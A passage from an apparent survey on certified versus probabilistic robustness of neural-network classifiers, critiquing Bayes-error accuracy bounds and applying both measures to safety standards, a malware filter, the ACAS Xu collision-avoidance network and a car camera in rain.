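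Webb and colleagues illustrate all three with a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The manufacturer has to decide whether the car is safe to sell, even if the network is neither perfectly robust nor small enough to verify. A numerical measure of robustness helps more with that decision than a failed proof.

The second premise is right but understates what certifiers offer. In the running example with c = 1.99 and r = 1, a certifier returns "no", but it can also prove that every radius below 0.995 is safe, so the network only just fails. Failures are also rare under uniform noise, with a violation probability of 0.25%. A user who faces no opponent will usually care more about this probability, while a user who faces one will care about the safe radius.

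### Is perfect robustness unattainable?

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to prove the first premise mathematically. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, and it is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class. If 90% of the images with the same pixel values show cats and the rest show dogs, no classifier can be right about more than 90% of them.

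Requiring a constant prediction over a region can limit the accuracy a classifier can achieve, because inputs near a boundary between classes may have neighbours with a different true label. Zhang and Sun model this effect by spreading each class's distribution over the perturbation region and measuring how much the classes overlap. For CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255, they calculate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49%. The best result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023.

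Overlapping classes do limit robust accuracy. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, requiring full robustness raised the lowest possible error from 2.3% to 15.9%. On Moons, an artificial dataset with a known distribution, Zhang and Sun computed a limit of 85.72% and trained a network that reached 84.24%.

The CIFAR-10 figure is much less convincing. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) had already reported a certified accuracy of 68.2% at the same radius, using randomised smoothing on the full test set. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports 70.7% for an L2 ball of radius 0.5, which contains the L∞ ball of radius 2/255. Each result exceeds the supposed limit by only about one and a half standard errors (the second used just 512 images), so chance could explain either, though a real upper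 limit should be harder to reach.

The formula also appears to be wrong. Suppose each input is a single number that can change by up to 1. Class A is spread evenly from −3.2 to −1.2, and class B from 1.2 to 3.2. The rule "predict B if the number is positive" classifies every input correctly under every allowed change, so the true limit is 100%. Zhang and Sun's formula gives 95.5% because it in effect perturbs the inputs twice. It spreads each class out by 1, then also excludes any point that is now within 1 of the other spread-out class.

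Another weakness is that Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution of CIFAR-10 images. They used kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump around each known image and adds up the bumps. This is very crude in 3,072 dimensions, and the bumps can overlap where real photographs don't. Their separate estimates of the ordinary Bayes error are 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. Even these look too high for CIFAR-10, since the best classifiers now label more than 99% of its test images correctly.

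By contrast, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that in four image datasets, images of different classes are much further apart than the usual ε. If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for every radius below r. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest genuine image. A cat picture changed by less than r keeps its label because it is still within r of a genuine cat picture and more than r from any genuine image of another class.

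Zhang and Sun reply that real labels are uncertain, since human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. That is a fair point about tiny, blurry pictures, but an image counts as disputed even if only one annotator dissents. The separation argument relies on distances between the images in a dataset, and images that nobody has collected could be closer together. The nearest-image classifier would also need every possible genuine image, so the proof gives no practical way to build it.

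*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) instead attributes the difficulty to learning, especially the amount of training data. On this view, robust classifiers exist, but ones that also work on new images are hard to find with current methods. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence so far. The networks discussed earlier reach certified accuracies of about 66% at 2/255 and 35% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so perfect robustness there is out of reach in practice, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

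### Why a tolerance costs so little accuracy

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) applies the same approach to predictions that only have to stay the same under most perturbations.

Take two inputs with different predictions, and let the noise around each be uniform in an L∞ ball of radius ε. Suppose both inputs pass at tolerance ρ. Every point where the two balls overlap disagrees with at least one of the two predictions. Each input can afford failures on at most a share ρ of its ball, so the overlap can fill at most 2ρ of a ball. With n input values, this means that the inputs must be at least

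2ε·(1 − (2ρ)^(1/n))

apart in the L∞ norm. If both predictions had certificates, the balls couldn't overlap at all and the distance would have to be more than 2ε.

| Input values n | Tolerance ρ | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.11ε |
| 3,072 | 10% | 0.001ε |
| 3,072 | one in a million | 0.009ε |

For an image, even a tolerance of one in a million requires very little separation between the classes, which is why probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy so little and gives so little protection against an attacker.

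*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* used a tolerance of 10% in its experiments. For the two image datasets, the calculated limit on probabilistic accuracy was close to the limit on ordinary accuracy and over 27% higher than the worst-case limit. Robey and colleagues' CVaR training came within 0.2% of the probabilistic limit on CIFAR-10. These limits use the earlier formula, so their exact values are equally doubtful, but the large difference between the probabilistic and worst-case limits fits the counting argument.

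The paper also proves that the best strategy is to predict whichever class wins a vote among perturbed copies of the input, much as randomised smoothing does. A vote among 100 copies raised probabilistic accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.07% to 81.38% for a network trained with data augmentation. For the CVaR network it rose only from 90.63% to 90.77%.

### From a violation probability to a failure rate

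Safety engineers work with tolerated failure rates. Zhao explains that they usually count failures per hour for a system that runs continuously, such as flight control software. They use the probability of failure per demand for a system that responds to occasional demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets bands for this probability. In the strictest band, a safety function must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands.

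Research on probabilistic robustness uses much looser tolerances. Zhang and Sun cite values from 1% to 50%. More importantly, a violation probability describes random changes to one input, while a failure rate describes a whole system in use. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the system, which may have backup sensors, fail-safes and human supervision.

The choice of noise distribution adds further uncertainty, as the search for unfavourable noise by Wang and colleagues showed. The gap is just as striking at smaller radii, here for noise that doesn't depend on the image:

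| L∞ radius | Failures, uniform noise | Failures, unfavourable noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.29% | 2.49% |
| 8/255 | 0.70% | 8.90% |
| 16/255 | 2.74% | 26.75% |

The failure rate is roughly ten times higher at each radius. Mangal, Nori and Orso suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, and say the result is still informative. It can be informative for comparing two networks under the same noise, but an error this large would make an estimate of how often a system fails unusable.

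Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, propose a way to connect the two kinds of number. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate how often the network's prediction differs from the true label in each. They weight each cell by its probability in the system's operational profile, a statistical description of how people will use the system. The weighted sum is the probability that the network misclassifies an input, and the method also gives a confidence level.

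Here is an invented example for a car's camera, with three very large cells:

| Conditions | Share of use | Misclassified in these conditions | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.001% | 0.0009% |
| Rain by day | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Rain at night | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |

The total is about 0.03%, and two thirds of it comes from the rarest conditions. If the car is sold somewhere with twice as much rain at night, the total rises to about 0.05% with no change to the network.

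The calculation can then include the rest of the system, such as a radar that must also fail for an accident to happen. If the radar misses 1% of objects, independently of the camera, both sensors fail about three times in a million. But rain may affect both, and if the radar misses 20% of the objects that the camera gets wrong, both fail about 60 times in a million.

Real cells have to be far smaller than these, and the input space for images has too many dimensions to divide up completely, so the method has to concentrate on the parts where real data lie. Zhao says that engineers still have to do this kind of modelling case by case, and lists complete case studies, from network to system, among the field's open problems.

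Operational profiles can also guide testing. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers waste effort on counterexamples that will almost never occur in use. They propose searching for likely ones instead, so that fixing them improves reliability. This makes sense for accidental failures, but against an attacker it could steer testers away from the inputs the attacker will choose.

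### What standards and regulators ask for

Current rules allow both measures and rarely set a numerical requirement for either. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, a standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods. Neither sets a perturbation radius or a failure rate that every network must meet.

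Aviation has gone furthest with formal methods. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on using them to assure machine learning. Its case study is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part. The properties of interest include whether the estimate stays stable when the inputs change slightly, and whether it falls as signs of wear increase. EASA's 2024 guidance asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable and handles adverse conditions, and formal methods are one way to provide that evidence.

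Numerical targets in aviation apply mainly to whole systems. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets levels of rigour for developing software and doesn't assign the software a failure probability, so a measured violation probability has no obvious place in it. Zhao nevertheless mentions DO-178C, alongside IEC 61508, as a source of acceptable risk thresholds.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a violation probability can describe. The article separately requires, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, for which a worst-case analysis is more relevant. The article prescribes neither a certificate nor a tolerance, so a developer has to justify the choice.

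### A malware filter

An attacker trying to evade a malware filter controls the whole input and only needs the program to run and do its damage. Gilmer and colleagues describe viruses that encrypt their contents and vary the code that decrypts them. They find it implausible that virus writers would restrict themselves to small changes in the features a filter measures.

A low violation probability gives little protection when an author can generate many variants. If each automatically generated variant has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past the filter, an author who independently generates 5,000 has a 99.3% chance that at least one will, and can then send that one to everybody.

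A certificate for a small norm ball isn't much better, but a different region can be useful. Suppose the filter checks for a list of suspicious features, and the program's author can add harmless code but can't remove any of those features without breaking the program. The region is every program with the same features plus any number of others. If the filter adds up scores and no feature has a negative score, adding features can never make a program look safer, which proves robustness over the whole region without a certifier.

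The proof fails once a malware author finds a way to hide a feature, for example by encrypting the code that contains it. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often use statistical filters even though they expect that a determined attacker can beat them. The filters still catch known malware from unsophisticated authors and help analysts decide what to examine first. The share of variants caught is a reasonable measure for these uses, as long as nobody presents it as evidence of protection against an author who adapts.

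### An aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is the strongest example in favor of certificates. Its regions are ranges of physical quantities, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, so a single proof can cover a whole class of encounters. These ranges also avoid a problem with image certificates, which require someone to decide how large a change in pixel brightness counts as small.

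The claim that perfect robustness is unattainable is also weak here, since the best certifiers can now prove or disprove every ACAS Xu instance in the competition. When a property holds, proving it does not require knowing how often each encounter occurs.

When a property fails, a probability is useful because it can show how serious the failure is. Webb and colleagues' method can estimate how much of the region leads to the wrong advice and, given a realistic distribution of encounters, how often that would happen. For networks this small, even plain sampling can bound a probability below one in a billion within minutes. But the bound is only as accurate as the distribution of encounters, which nobody is likely to know that precisely.

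Neither result is enough to determine whether the aircraft is safe, because safety also depends on how accurate its sensors are, how it carries out the advice, and what the other aircraft does.

### A camera in rain

Probability is the natural measure for a car's camera in bad weather, because no attacker chooses where the raindrops fall. A norm ball describes rain badly, since a drop on the lens can blur or distort a large part of the picture and change many pixels by a lot. A box around a set of rainy images has the same drawback as the MetaRoom boxes, because the network could fail on images in the box that no rain could produce.

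For rain on a camera lens, it makes more sense to record or simulate rain and count the network's failures than to certify its predictions over a bounded region. The difficult part is deciding what counts as one trial. A drop can stay on the lens for many frames, so 10,000 frames from ten drives amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent samples. If the drives are independent and none contains a failure, the 95% upper bound on the share of drives with a failure is 26%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free drives.

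Test drives have to match the conditions in which people will use the car. If the tests took place in light rain by day, the result is weak evidence of how the car will perform in a storm at night. Certificates can still help with simpler changes that occur in the same weather, such as a limited loss of brightness or contrast, because a few numbers describe these changes completely.
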